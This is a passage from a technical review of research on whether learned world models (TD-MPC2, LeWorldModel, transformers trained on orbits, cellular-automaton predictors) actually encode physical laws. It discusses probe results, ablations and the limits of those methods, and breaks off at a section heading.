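Probes on the trained models suggested that they represent velocities less accurately than positions and angles. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and angles and 3–22% for velocities, and image models did much worse than state models on velocities. Position probes cannot reveal this problem because, according to *Frozen in a Frame*, they score well whether or not the observations determine velocity.

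To test how much velocity matters, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image models on CartPole with the true velocities as an extra input and one frame of context instead of three. The models received the velocities only while encoding observations, so the predictor had to compute how they changed during a rollout.

| Input | TD-MPC2: consistency, 10 steps | TD-MPC2: velocity error | LeWorldModel: consistency, 10 steps | LeWorldModel: velocity error | LeWorldModel: reward |
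|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| Three frames | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |
| Three frames and velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 178 |
| One frame | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% | 171 |
| One frame and velocity | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% | 195 |

With one input frame, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the shuffled control. This is expected, because a single frame contains no motion. Supplying the true velocity cut the error to 1–2% and raised TD-MPC2's consistency from about 30% to about 80%. Over ten steps, missing velocity therefore explains much of the gap between models trained on images and those trained on states, but it explains less over longer horizons. The one-frame TD-MPC2 with true velocities was 79.5% consistent after ten steps but 5.0% after thirty, compared with 83.4% for the version trained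 on states.

The one-frame rows are harder to interpret. TD-MPC2 lost almost all information about velocity when its context shrank from three frames to one, yet its consistency barely changed. Its rollouts may have made little use of the velocities it could extract from three frames. But a latent without velocity also leaves the predictor less to predict, so the two scores do not measure quite the same task. LeWorldModel's 79.4% is surprisingly high for a model with no velocity information. It probably helps that the test episodes start almost at rest, since the starting position and the actions then largely determine the next few steps.

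Better velocities did not reliably improve rewards. LeWorldModel gained 24 to 27 points but remained far below its state version, and TD-MPC2's reward changed little. DreamerV3's consistency fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, but the intervention had barely reduced its velocity error, from 9.5% to 8.1%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect a mismatch within DreamerV3, because the velocities went to the part that interprets new observations but not to the part that predicts ahead. The DreamerV3 result is therefore weak evidence about whether velocity matters.

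### The same state in harder coordinates

Images also differ from states in that they depend on the state nonlinearly. To isolate this difference, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the camera with a fixed function that passes CartPole's five state variables through up to three layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its five inputs, and between layers the function multiplies every negative value by 0.2. The law of motion stays the same, and because every operation is invertible, the model receives complete information about the state.

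The effect of the negative values is easiest to see in a single quantity that falls steadily:

0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2

After the scrambling step it becomes

0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.02, −0.04

The ablation makes steady motion seem to slow to a fifth of its speed for no physical reason. This removes the simplicity of the motion but keeps the smoothness that a copier relies on, because small changes in the state still cause small changes in the input.

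LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling and failed with two or three. The scrambling changes negative values only between layers, so a single layer is linear, and the failures began when the scrambling became nonlinear. The probe's position errors differed by only a small amount, from about 0.5% with one layer to just over 1.5% with two. The image model, which also failed, had an error of slightly more than 1%. Consistency fell along with the reward.

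This result shows that missing information can't fully explain the models' failures on images. It is also evidence against the idea that a model trained on prediction will learn the law whenever the data determine it. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used only one random scrambler at each depth, so the exact depth at which LeWorldModel fails may not be typical.

### Reward and consistency over thirty tasks

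Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider analysed a published version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters to see whether their main finding extends beyond three systems. The model had learned 30 control tasks with 11 different bodies from true states. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and consistency after 30 steps was −0.11, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.56).

A correlation across tasks is a rough measure, since tasks differ in how hard they are to predict and how much prediction they require, so individual tasks are better evidence. On most walking-robot tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its consistency was close to zero. Consistency also fell as the number of state variables rose, with a correlation of −0.53. The tasks with many state variables include walkers and hoppers, so some of this decline may come from their feet hitting the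 ground instead of the number of variables.

These experiments cover three model families and deterministic systems with smooth controls. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples to the assumption that a successful agent must have an accurate model. They do not claim that every latent world model fails in the same way, and noisy or partly hidden systems could produce other failures.

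### Receiving touch and predicting touch

The training target can also be ablated. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object looks the same in every episode, but its mass, drag and contact stiffness vary. These are parameters of the law governing the object's motion, so they bear more directly on causal structure than positions do.

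Each parameter affects different observations. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass determines how much a push changes its speed. Stiffness mostly affects the force during contact, which in PokeWorld is k·d^1.5 for stiffness k and overlap d. If a collision loses no energy, the object leaves at the same speed however stiff it is, but the peak force is proportional to k^0.4. The stiffest objects are 12 times as stiff as the softest, so the peak force varies by a factor of about 2.7 while the motion hardly changes.

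Tan and colleagues trained JEPA world models with the same data, architecture and amount of computation. The models differed only in which sensors they received and which they had to predict alongside future latents. The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict the parameters from the predictor's internal state. The table gives the R² of each probe.

| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Stiffness | Mass |
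|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Images | Finger motion | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The probe could read nothing about stiffness from the second-row model, even though that model received the full touch signal. Probes with hidden layers did no better. A separate network trained on the correct stiffness values recovered stiffness from the same sensors with an R² of 0.78, so the sensor data did contain the information. A model that never received touch but had to predict it scored 0.43.

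Tan and colleagues attribute this to the loss. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome given what the model has encoded, so encoding a parameter lowers the loss only if the parameter changes that average. Stiffness barely affects future images but strongly affects future touch. In an ablation that supports this explanation, they lowered the weight of contact frames in the touch loss, and the stiffness score fell from 0.49 at a weight of 4 to 0.31 at 1, 0.10 at 0.25 and 0.00 at 0. They did only one training run per weight, but the decline is large and steady.

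Training models to predict further ahead had a similar effect on velocity. Two balls that start at the same position and move at 2.0 and 2.5 pixels per frame are half a pixel apart after one frame, but eight pixels apart after sixteen. In image-only models, predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead instead of only 1 raised the velocity score from 0.30 to 0.64. Making three separate predictions of the next step, with the same total weight in the loss, raised it only to 0.39, so most of the gain came from the longer horizon. This suggests that training on the next frame alone does little to make a model encode the motion that a physical law depends on.

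Tan and colleagues probed networks for the force at the wrist, using recordings of a real robot arm. The probe scored 0.91 on an untrained network that received the force signal. With the same inputs, it scored −0.16 after the network was trained to predict only latents, and 0.88 after it was trained to predict force as well. Training to predict force therefore preserved information already in the input, which was lost when the network predicted only latents. Predicting force without receiving it as input did not help, whereas in PokeWorld it did.

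### Parameters that are readable but misused

Tan and colleagues also tested whether forecasts depended correctly on the hidden parameters. They varied a parameter and divided the change in the predicted outcome by the change in the simulator's outcome. The ratio is 1 if the model's dependence on the parameter matches the physics and 0 if the forecast doesn't depend on it.

For drag, the probe scores were misleading in both directions. The model in the last row of the table scored only 0.12 for drag on recordings with contact, yet its predicted glide distances shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04. Another model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable during glides, but it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

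The extra targets raised the probe's score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. The ratio for the effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error in the predicted effect did not fall. Tan and colleagues then froze this model and trained new prediction heads on simulated pushes. The relative error was 0.34 for a head trained to predict future latents and 0.19 for a head trained directly on the difference the push made. They conclude that the head's objective limited the forecasts more than the content of the latents did.

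The paper's appendix qualifies this conclusion. On the model without the extra targets, the head trained on differences also reached an error of 0.19, but its forecasts hardly depended on mass (a ratio of 0.06). A model can therefore halve its error in predicting an action's effect by learning the typical effect of a push, without learning that heavy objects move less.

PokeWorld has only three hidden parameters, and the models have about five million weights, so larger models might encode more without special targets. Still, the results show that a model can predict images with low error without encoding one of the law's parameters at all.

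### The ball that acts alone and the ball under control

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, and a red ball moves only when an action pushes it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

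To find out what the latents encode, Zhu and colleagues compared the distance between the latents of two frames with how far each ball had moved between them. The rank correlation was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball. SIGReg had spread the latents out as intended, but the distances between them tracked the movement of the wrong ball. They call this "physical representation laziness".

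Planning with LeWorldModel reached targets four steps away in only 1.1% of trials. The planner is guided by the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent, which contained almost no information about the ball that the actions could move.

The correlation is a weaker measure than a probe, because a latent can contain an object's position even if distances between latents don't reflect it. In the same paper, LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.8% of trials on Reacher and 66.4% on a task with a robot arm and a cube, although its correlations were only 0.010 and 0.020. The near-zero value for the red ball therefore shows that the planner could not use the ball's position through distance, but it does not prove that the position was absent from the latent.

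Zhu and colleagues then added a small head that learned to recover the balls' positions from the latents during training, using labels from the simulator. The red ball's correlation rose to 0.431 and success at four steps rose to 92.4%, while the white ball's correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.325. So the architecture could represent the red ball, but the usual objective did not make it do so. With six white balls, plain LeWorldModel's latents tracked neither the red ball nor the white ones.

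These failures do not fit the simplest form of the regularity explanation, because a bouncing ball is not a slow feature. In the two-ball scene, the model may have learned something about how the world moves by itself but not what actions do, which is the more serious gap for questions about interventions.

### Slowness as a help

Smoothness in time can also help a model recover the state. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied first-person video from two mazes and a Minecraft map, each with a fixed layout. A model trained on the agent's true position and direction produced almost perfect rollouts for 63 steps. A model with the same architecture that used latents from a standard image autoencoder went wrong quickly, so in these worlds the dynamics were learnable and the latents were the main obstacle.

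The autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, so it gave similar latents to walls of the same colour, even at opposite ends of the maze. As a result, the predicted view in long rollouts jumped between distant places that looked alike or stayed in front of one wall for thousands of frames.

Xia and colleagues added two losses to the autoencoder. The slowness loss pulls together the latents of all frames within a short stretch of video. The uniformity loss pushes apart latents from different recordings, by minimising

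log of the average of exp(−2 · distance²)

This expression reaches its maximum, 0, when all the latents are identical. Together, the losses reduced the error of a probe for position and direction from 0.106 to 0.058 in the larger maze, and rollouts stayed accurate for much longer, though not nearly as long as those of the model with true positions.

The ablation removed one loss at a time. When the uniformity loss was left out of training, its value rose to 0 and the slowness loss fell to 0.00015, which shows that the latents had collapsed. Without the slowness loss, the latents stayed spread out, but frames from the same stretch were about four times as far apart as in the full version (0.46 against 0.11). Rollouts from both reduced versions diverged until they produced no valid numbers. The ablation therefore shows that the method needs both losses, but it doesn't measure how much each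 contributes to accuracy.

Slowness works here because an agent in a maze cannot jump from one place to another. Frames that are close in time therefore come from nearby places, while different walls that look alike usually appear far apart in time. The smoothness of the data thus provides evidence about the layout, much as the identifiability theorem for LeJEPA would suggest. But the model still learns the map of one maze, and Xia and colleagues did not move any walls to test whether it had learned a general rule about them.

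The benefit also depends on whether the slowly changing features are the ones relevant to the task. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) used only the slow part of the latents to judge how close a robot arm was to its goal, which improved results in 14 of 15 combinations of policy and task. In those simulations, objects stay still unless the robot moves them, so the slow features are the relevant ones. In scenes where other things move, the method could discard fast-moving objects that matter and keep slow distractions, according to the paper.

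### Laws tested one at a time

SmallWorlds, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests world models without an encoder or a reward. The models receive the complete state, learn from randomly collected episodes and then predict 90 steps after seeing 10. The four architectures are DreamerV3's recurrent dynamics model, a transformer, a diffusion model and MoSim, which learns the rate at which the state changes. The table gives their mean squared errors, which are comparable within a row but not between rows.

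| Motion | DreamerV3 dynamics | Transformer | Diffusion | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cylinder | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |
| Ball on a string | 0.823 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Steady rotation | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |
| Spinning top | 341.6 | 64.08 | 2.32 | 0.632 |

Even when the architectures are given the exact state, their results on the ball on a string differ by factors of several hundred. Some of the difficulty in learning a law therefore comes from the predictor, which complicates the conclusion that Xia and colleagues drew from their mazes. Their predictor was almost perfect when given the true position, but movement through a fixed maze may be easier to learn than the motion of a spinning top.

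MoSim's advantage probably comes from its inductive bias. Mechanics describes how positions and velocities change, and MoSim has this form built in, including which inputs are positions and which are velocities. *world2vec* (2026) applies a similar idea to learned latents. Its encoder takes a short history of observations, and its predictor outputs the latent's rate of change, which the model integrates over the rollout. MoSim's errors still grew exponentially over long rollouts. Li and colleagues attribute this to MoSim computing each state only from the previous one, with no way to correct mistakes. In an unstable system, errors would grow this way even with a nearly exact law.

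The four motions in the table are also smooth most of the time, and the results include no copying baseline. SmallWorlds also contains tasks with bouncing balls and elastic collisions, where separate errors around each impact would be more informative.

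## Planetary orbits: fitting curves or computing forces

A planet's path has no bounces or contacts, so errors at abrupt events can't show whether a model has learned the law behind it. Astronomers can forecast the path in two ways. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so an astronomer can fit that curve to past positions and extend it. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gives the force on the planet at its current position, and that force determines how its motion changes. Both methods forecast an undisturbed orbit accurately, but only Newton's also works for a spacecraft that fires its engine.

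### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system has a star and up to ten planets, which obey Newton's law of gravitation except that the planets don't pull on one another. The training sequences list the x and y coordinates of every body in turn, at intervals of one week in half of the systems and six months in the other half. The model never receives a mass or a velocity.

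The transformer's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. That figure alone is weak evidence, because copying the previous position had only 0.15% of the squared error of guessing each orbit's mean. But the transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from copying when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead, so it had clearly learned much more than that planets move slowly.

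### The inductive-bias probe

In their inductive-bias probe, Vafa and colleagues retrain the network on a little new data and examine how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the network frozen. A few examples are consistent with many possible answers, so how the model generalises depends on its built-in assumptions. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise as though the output depends on the physical state. For a star and one planet, the state consists of six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity, and the two masses.

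Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct output was a different random linear function of the state. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the transformer on each one and ran all 100 copies on the same unseen inputs. For any two inputs i and j, they then calculated

average over the 100 copies of (output for i − output for j)²

Suppose i and j come from different solar systems but have almost the same state. Any linear function of the state gives them nearly equal values, so copies that generalise from the state should give them nearly equal outputs, whichever function they were learning. If the states are very different, the outputs should usually differ too.

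For comparison, Vafa and colleagues fitted an "oracle", a simple model with direct access to the true state, to such functions. If the transformer generalised like the oracle, its outputs for any two inputs would differ by about as much as the oracle's, and a plot of one difference against the other would follow the diagonal. The points lay well away from the diagonal. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

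### The missing law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces directly. Given the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search over possible formulas, to summarise its predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found the correct law all five times when it used predictions from an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states.

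Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random subsets of the same network's predictions on the same test set, so the changing formulas more likely mean that no simple formula fits those predictions.

Another problem with the main experiment is that the state and the force both include the planet's mass, which no model could infer from positions because a light planet's path around a heavy star doesn't depend on the planet's mass. To address this, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move and their motion reveals the masses. They also gave it two labelled points from every test orbit. The transformer still generalised poorly, and symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁·e^(−r), which at least falls with distance but is not Newton's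 law.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning itself destroys the physical information it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning replaced information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, with information about constants such as mass in the deeper layers. Correlations with the true values could fall to about 0.05. A linear probe on the frozen network recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even for systems outside the training range.

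This limits what the inductive-bias probe can show, because a network may contain a quantity without using it to learn something new. But fine-tuning is not always so destructive. When Internò and colleagues tested networks on the energy of a simulated turbulent gas, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81, against 0.83 for the best frozen probe. The failure to generalise matters in itself, because people mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks.

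### Coordinates as 7,000 unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a separate token with its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that started out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are 0.014 AU apart, but their embeddings were initially as unrelated as those of bins at opposite ends of the range. The network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours.

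The network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the published network's embeddings for the direction that best matched the true coordinate, and got an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. For evenly spaced bins, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. In this map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map. The network's accurate forecasts suggest that it may store a better map in a nonlinear form.

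To find out when a good map emerges, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33

With 10,000 training tokens, this gives an error of about 0.8% for 128 bins and 13% for 1,024. If the number of bins doubles, the map therefore needs slightly more than twice as much data to stay equally good. Lengthening the embeddings helped only up to a length of about eight numbers.

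The formula alone can't explain the original failure. If it held at any scale, 20 billion tokens would have been more than enough for an almost perfect map with 7,000 bins. But Liu and colleagues found that it breaks down. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, adding data helped less and less, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

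A simpler remedy is to feed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Liu and colleagues tested this on simpler data, with one planet per system and the same star in every system. The network received the first 50 positions of an orbit and had to generate the next 50.

At first, the continuous model's small errors grew at each step until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this drift because each prediction must fall in an existing bin, while a continuous prediction can take any value. A network trained only on perfect histories also doesn't learn to correct its own errors. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the target exact. Moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits with semi-major axes of 0.5 to 2) gave the best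 rollouts.

Continuous coordinates outperformed tokens at every dataset size when the coordinates had the best noise level and the tokens had the best number of bins. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the network did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then restricted how far back it could look. The reason for this restriction lies in Newton's law, which makes a planet's acceleration a(t) depend on its current position r(t). Over a short interval dt, the next position is approximately

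r(t+dt) = 2r(t) − r(t−dt) + a(t)·dt²

The terms 2r(t) − r(t−dt) add the last displacement to the current position, as if the planet were coasting in a straight line. The acceleration term bends the path towards the sun. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, the acceleration has size 1/r² and dt is 0.2. On a circular orbit of radius 1, copying the current position gives an error of 0.20 in the next one, coasting gives 0.04, and the full update gives 0.0001. The last two positions and the acceleration are therefore enough, and older positions add nothing if those two are exact.

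Kepler's method needs more history. Every point on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

r = p − A·x − B·y

where r is the distance from the sun and the constants p, A and B set the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Three past positions give three linear equations, which determine the constants, while two positions leave the ellipse open unless the law of motion fills the gap. A hundred positions also allow a network to average out errors. The two-position update amplifies errors instead: if each position has an independent error of size σ, then 2r(t) − r(t−dt) has an error of about 2.2σ.

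Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and probed every layer for the quantities that each method needs. The table gives the R² from the best layer. The force quantities are the force's size and its two components. The ellipse quantities are the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the place where the planet is closest to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

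| Quantities | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, each increase in context made the ellipse easier to decode and the force harder to decode. These opposite trends are more convincing together than either row alone, because a network that was better overall would score higher on both.

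The networks with longer contexts also made more accurate forecasts, so choosing the context length by prediction error would have selected the network that fits ellipses. This is direct evidence that accurate predictors can contain different models of the same data, and that the more accurate one is not necessarily closer to the underlying law.

In the bouncing-ball example, smoothness in time let a model score well without a collision rule, but in these experiments smoothness in space seems to be a precondition for learning the force law. A network can hardly find a law that depends on distance if it doesn't represent which positions are close together. Networks with continuous coordinates and long contexts still tended to fit ellipses rather than compute forces, so spatial smoothness is not sufficient. Liu and colleagues do not report a network with 7,000 tokens and a context of two, which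 would show whether it is strictly necessary.

### Better forecasts without a better force

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long context and tried to improve the forecasts in other ways. It compared two networks that predict each planet's movement relative to its star, one of which also had a small module that calculates the relative positions and motion of pairs of bodies. The module cut the squared forecast error from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². But linear probes for acceleration on the frozen networks did almost no better than predicting zero acceleration. Their error was 98.7% of the error from that prediction without the module and 98.8% with it.

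This result seems to conflict with the frozen-probe result of Internò and colleagues. The difference may come from the training data, since Christou and colleagues used 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million. It may also come from the measure, since a prediction can correlate well with the true value and still have the wrong magnitude.

Christou and colleagues also trained networks to report physical quantities alongside their forecasts. Reporting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the average forecast error over three runs from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in every run. Reporting the force did not reliably improve forecasts. The average error rose to 4.88 AU², but the runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance.

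### Does the network use the force?

The force scores in the context experiment are weaker evidence than they look. Rearranging the two-step update gives

a(t) = [r(t+dt) − 2r(t) + r(t−dt)] / dt²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the network's output and its two inputs. A linear probe can therefore find the components of the force in any sufficiently accurate network that represents all three linearly, regardless of how the network makes its forecast. The size of the force is a better test because it is not a weighted sum of positions. But every system in this dataset has the same star, so the size depends only on the planet's distance from it, and a probe might partly recover it even from an untrained network.

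Liu and colleagues do not report an untrained control. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes a similar search for physical quantities, in which four of six untrained networks passed the threshold that its authors had previously used as evidence.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, set a higher standard for showing that a network uses a quantity. They ask whether a probe can read it, whether networks that encode it better also predict better, whether it explains most of the variation in some hidden state, and whether changing it changes the output as expected. The last criterion is the hardest to meet. They trained 25 small transformers to infer a slope w from examples of y = wx, then tried to set w to 0.5 inside each network. This worked fully in four, partly in five and not at all in sixteen. *The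 Objective Decides* (2026) similarly finds that the training objective determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity it represents.

The same test for orbits would double the force inside the network. On the circular orbit of radius 1, this should move the next predicted position 0.04 closer to the sun. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so their results show that a short context lets probes read the force, but only suggest that the network uses it to make predictions.

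### How much the researchers built in

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two knowing that Newton's law requires two positions. Two are enough only because the star in their experiment is always the same. In the systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, so a model would need a third position, which shows how much the path has bent, to work out how strongly the star pulls. The problem in the experiment with a context of two is therefore easier than the one on which the original transformer failed.

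Liu and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that their assumptions contain little information about gravity. Smooth coordinates, tolerance of noise and reliance on recent events apply to many physical systems, and none of them implies an inverse-square law. Earlier successes relied on more built-in physics. Vafa and colleagues cite *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), in which a graph network recovered the law of gravity, but with Newton's laws of motion built into it. Still, the right context length for an unknown law would be hard to choose, especially when the wrong one gives a lower prediction error.

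### Kepler's ellipses are also true

Fitting an ellipse is a valid way to predict an orbit. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the study, Liu argues that one task can have several valid world models, just as people can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. If a network only has to continue undisturbed orbits, its training does not favour forces over ellipses. Liu expects more varied tasks to favour forces, because ellipses are useless for chaotic motion. He also advises against a hard limit on context, since some information, such as the content of a long video, requires a long memory.

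Sometimes the data can't determine which law is right. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both forces have strength 1 at radius 1, an object in a circular orbit at that radius moves identically under either, so no recording of that orbit, however long, can show which force is acting. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force.

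The orbits in *From Kepler to Newton* don't have this ambiguity because they range from nearly circular to very elongated and cover many distances, which is enough to rule out a spring force. The networks with short and long contexts learned from the same kind of orbits but encoded different quantities, so data sufficient to identify a law don't ensure that a network will represent it.

An intervention could show whether the difference matters. If a spacecraft fires its engine briefly, a network that applies the two-step update needs only two positions from after the burn to forecast the new orbit. At that point, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using 98 from the old orbit. Its forecasts should stay wrong until it learns to ignore those positions or enough new ones arrive. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to predict better in unfamiliar situations,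 but they tested only undisturbed orbits.

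## Symbolic sequences: cellular automata, board games and hidden graphs

A planet's next position is always close to its last one, so a network can forecast an orbit well without computing forces. In a symbolic sequence, such as the moves of a board game or the black and white cells of a grid, values can flip from one step to the next, and assuming smooth change helps little. Researchers also choose the rule themselves, so they know it exactly and can mark every prediction right or wrong. Symbolic tasks can therefore supply data that changes abruptly but follows a rule, which is where the predictions of the causal and regularity explanations differ most.

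### Reading a rule off eight frames

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests world models on an 8 by 8 grid of black and white cells. The edges wrap around, so the leftmost column adjoins the rightmost. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. Two colours and nine possible counts make 18 situations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible rules. In one of them, Conway's Game of Life, a white cell turns black if exactly three neighbours are black, a black cell stays black if two or three are, and every other cell becomes or stays white.

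The model receives eight frames and predicts the next eight, without ever receiving the table. If the rule is new, the model has to infer it from the frames. Take the middle cell of this patch from the last observed frame, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

```
1 0 0
0 0 1
0 1 0
```

The cell is white and has three black neighbours. An earlier frame contains another white cell with three black neighbours:

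```
0 1 1
0 0 0
1 0 0
```

If that cell was black one frame later, the first cell will also turn black, because the same table applies to every cell at every step. The black neighbours are in different places in the two patches, and the second patch can come from anywhere on the grid, so a model can't get the answer by copying or by relying on nearness. The eight frames contain 448 examples (seven steps of 64 cells) for the table's 18 rows, but the rarest situations each make up only about 0.2% of cells, or roughly one example.

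Guo and Liu set four levels of difficulty. At the first, the rule is always the Game of Life. At the second, the model gets new sequences from the 131,072 rules in its training data, and at the third, it gets sequences from the 131,072 rules that were not. At the fourth, the frames contain no example of a situation that the model will need. Such examples were also missing by chance from a third of the sequences for the second and third levels, so Guo and Liu discarded those sequences.

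A rollout counts as correct only if all 512 predicted cells (eight frames of 64) are right. The score is this strict because accuracy per cell can hide errors in the rule. If a model gets each cell right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, the share of rollouts it completes is

0.999^512 ≈ 0.60

A model would need about 99.998% accuracy per cell to complete 99% of rollouts. The formula is only a guide, because real errors cluster. In one training run, LifeGPT, a transformer from earlier work, predicted 99.8% of cells correctly one step ahead and completed 47% of rollouts, compared with the 36% given by the formula.

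### A local network that cannot infer the rule

Guo and Liu trained three standard designs on the same data: a convolutional network, a transformer in four sizes and a diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of perfect rollouts, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Game of Life | Unseen rules | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 116,000 | 100 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
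| Transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 2.9 million | 100 | 37.3 | 43.1 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6.6 million | 100 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Diffusion model | 86,000 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The convolutional network is local by construction and runs the Game of Life perfectly for eight steps, so it can learn and apply a causal rule. On unseen rules it predicts 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead but completes only 18.9% of rollouts. A predictor that ignored the evidence would complete 4.1%, so some of these worlds must be easy. Training for five times as long raised the network's completion rate only to about 20.6%.

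Built-in locality helps the network learn one rule from millions of examples, but it is not enough for the network to learn how to work out a rule from eight frames. Missing information does not explain this failure, because the network's input covers the whole grid and all eight frames. Unfamiliar rules don't explain it either, since the network completed only 22.6% of rollouts under rules from its training data.

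### Giving a transformer the second dimension

A transformer receives each frame as a sequence of 64 tokens, row by row, so it must learn which tokens are neighbours. The transformers in the table learned a separate position vector for every place in the sequence. Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. With this encoding, the two-layer transformer completed only 39.1% of Game of Life rollouts.

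Because the grid wraps at its edges, neighbouring cells are not always the same distance apart in the sequence. A cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but for a cell in the first column it is at the far end of the row, 57 tokens back. The 28 border cells make up 44% of the grid but accounted for 95% of the errors. When Guo and Liu encoded the row and column separately, with the same number of parameters and the same starting weights, the score rose to 100%.

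This ablation changes only how the network represents position. As with the coordinates of planets, the network needed to represent well which places are close together before it could apply the rule reliably. However, the benefit is narrower than the rise from 39.1% to 100% suggests, because learned position vectors also give 100% on the Game of Life. On unseen rules, two-dimensional encoding did not help the two-layer transformer (17.2% without it and 15.8% with it). It raised the four-layer transformer from 82.6% to 99.3%, but much of that gain came from a single poor run without the encoding, and Guo and Liu do not treat the gain as established.

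### Storing each situation with its outcome

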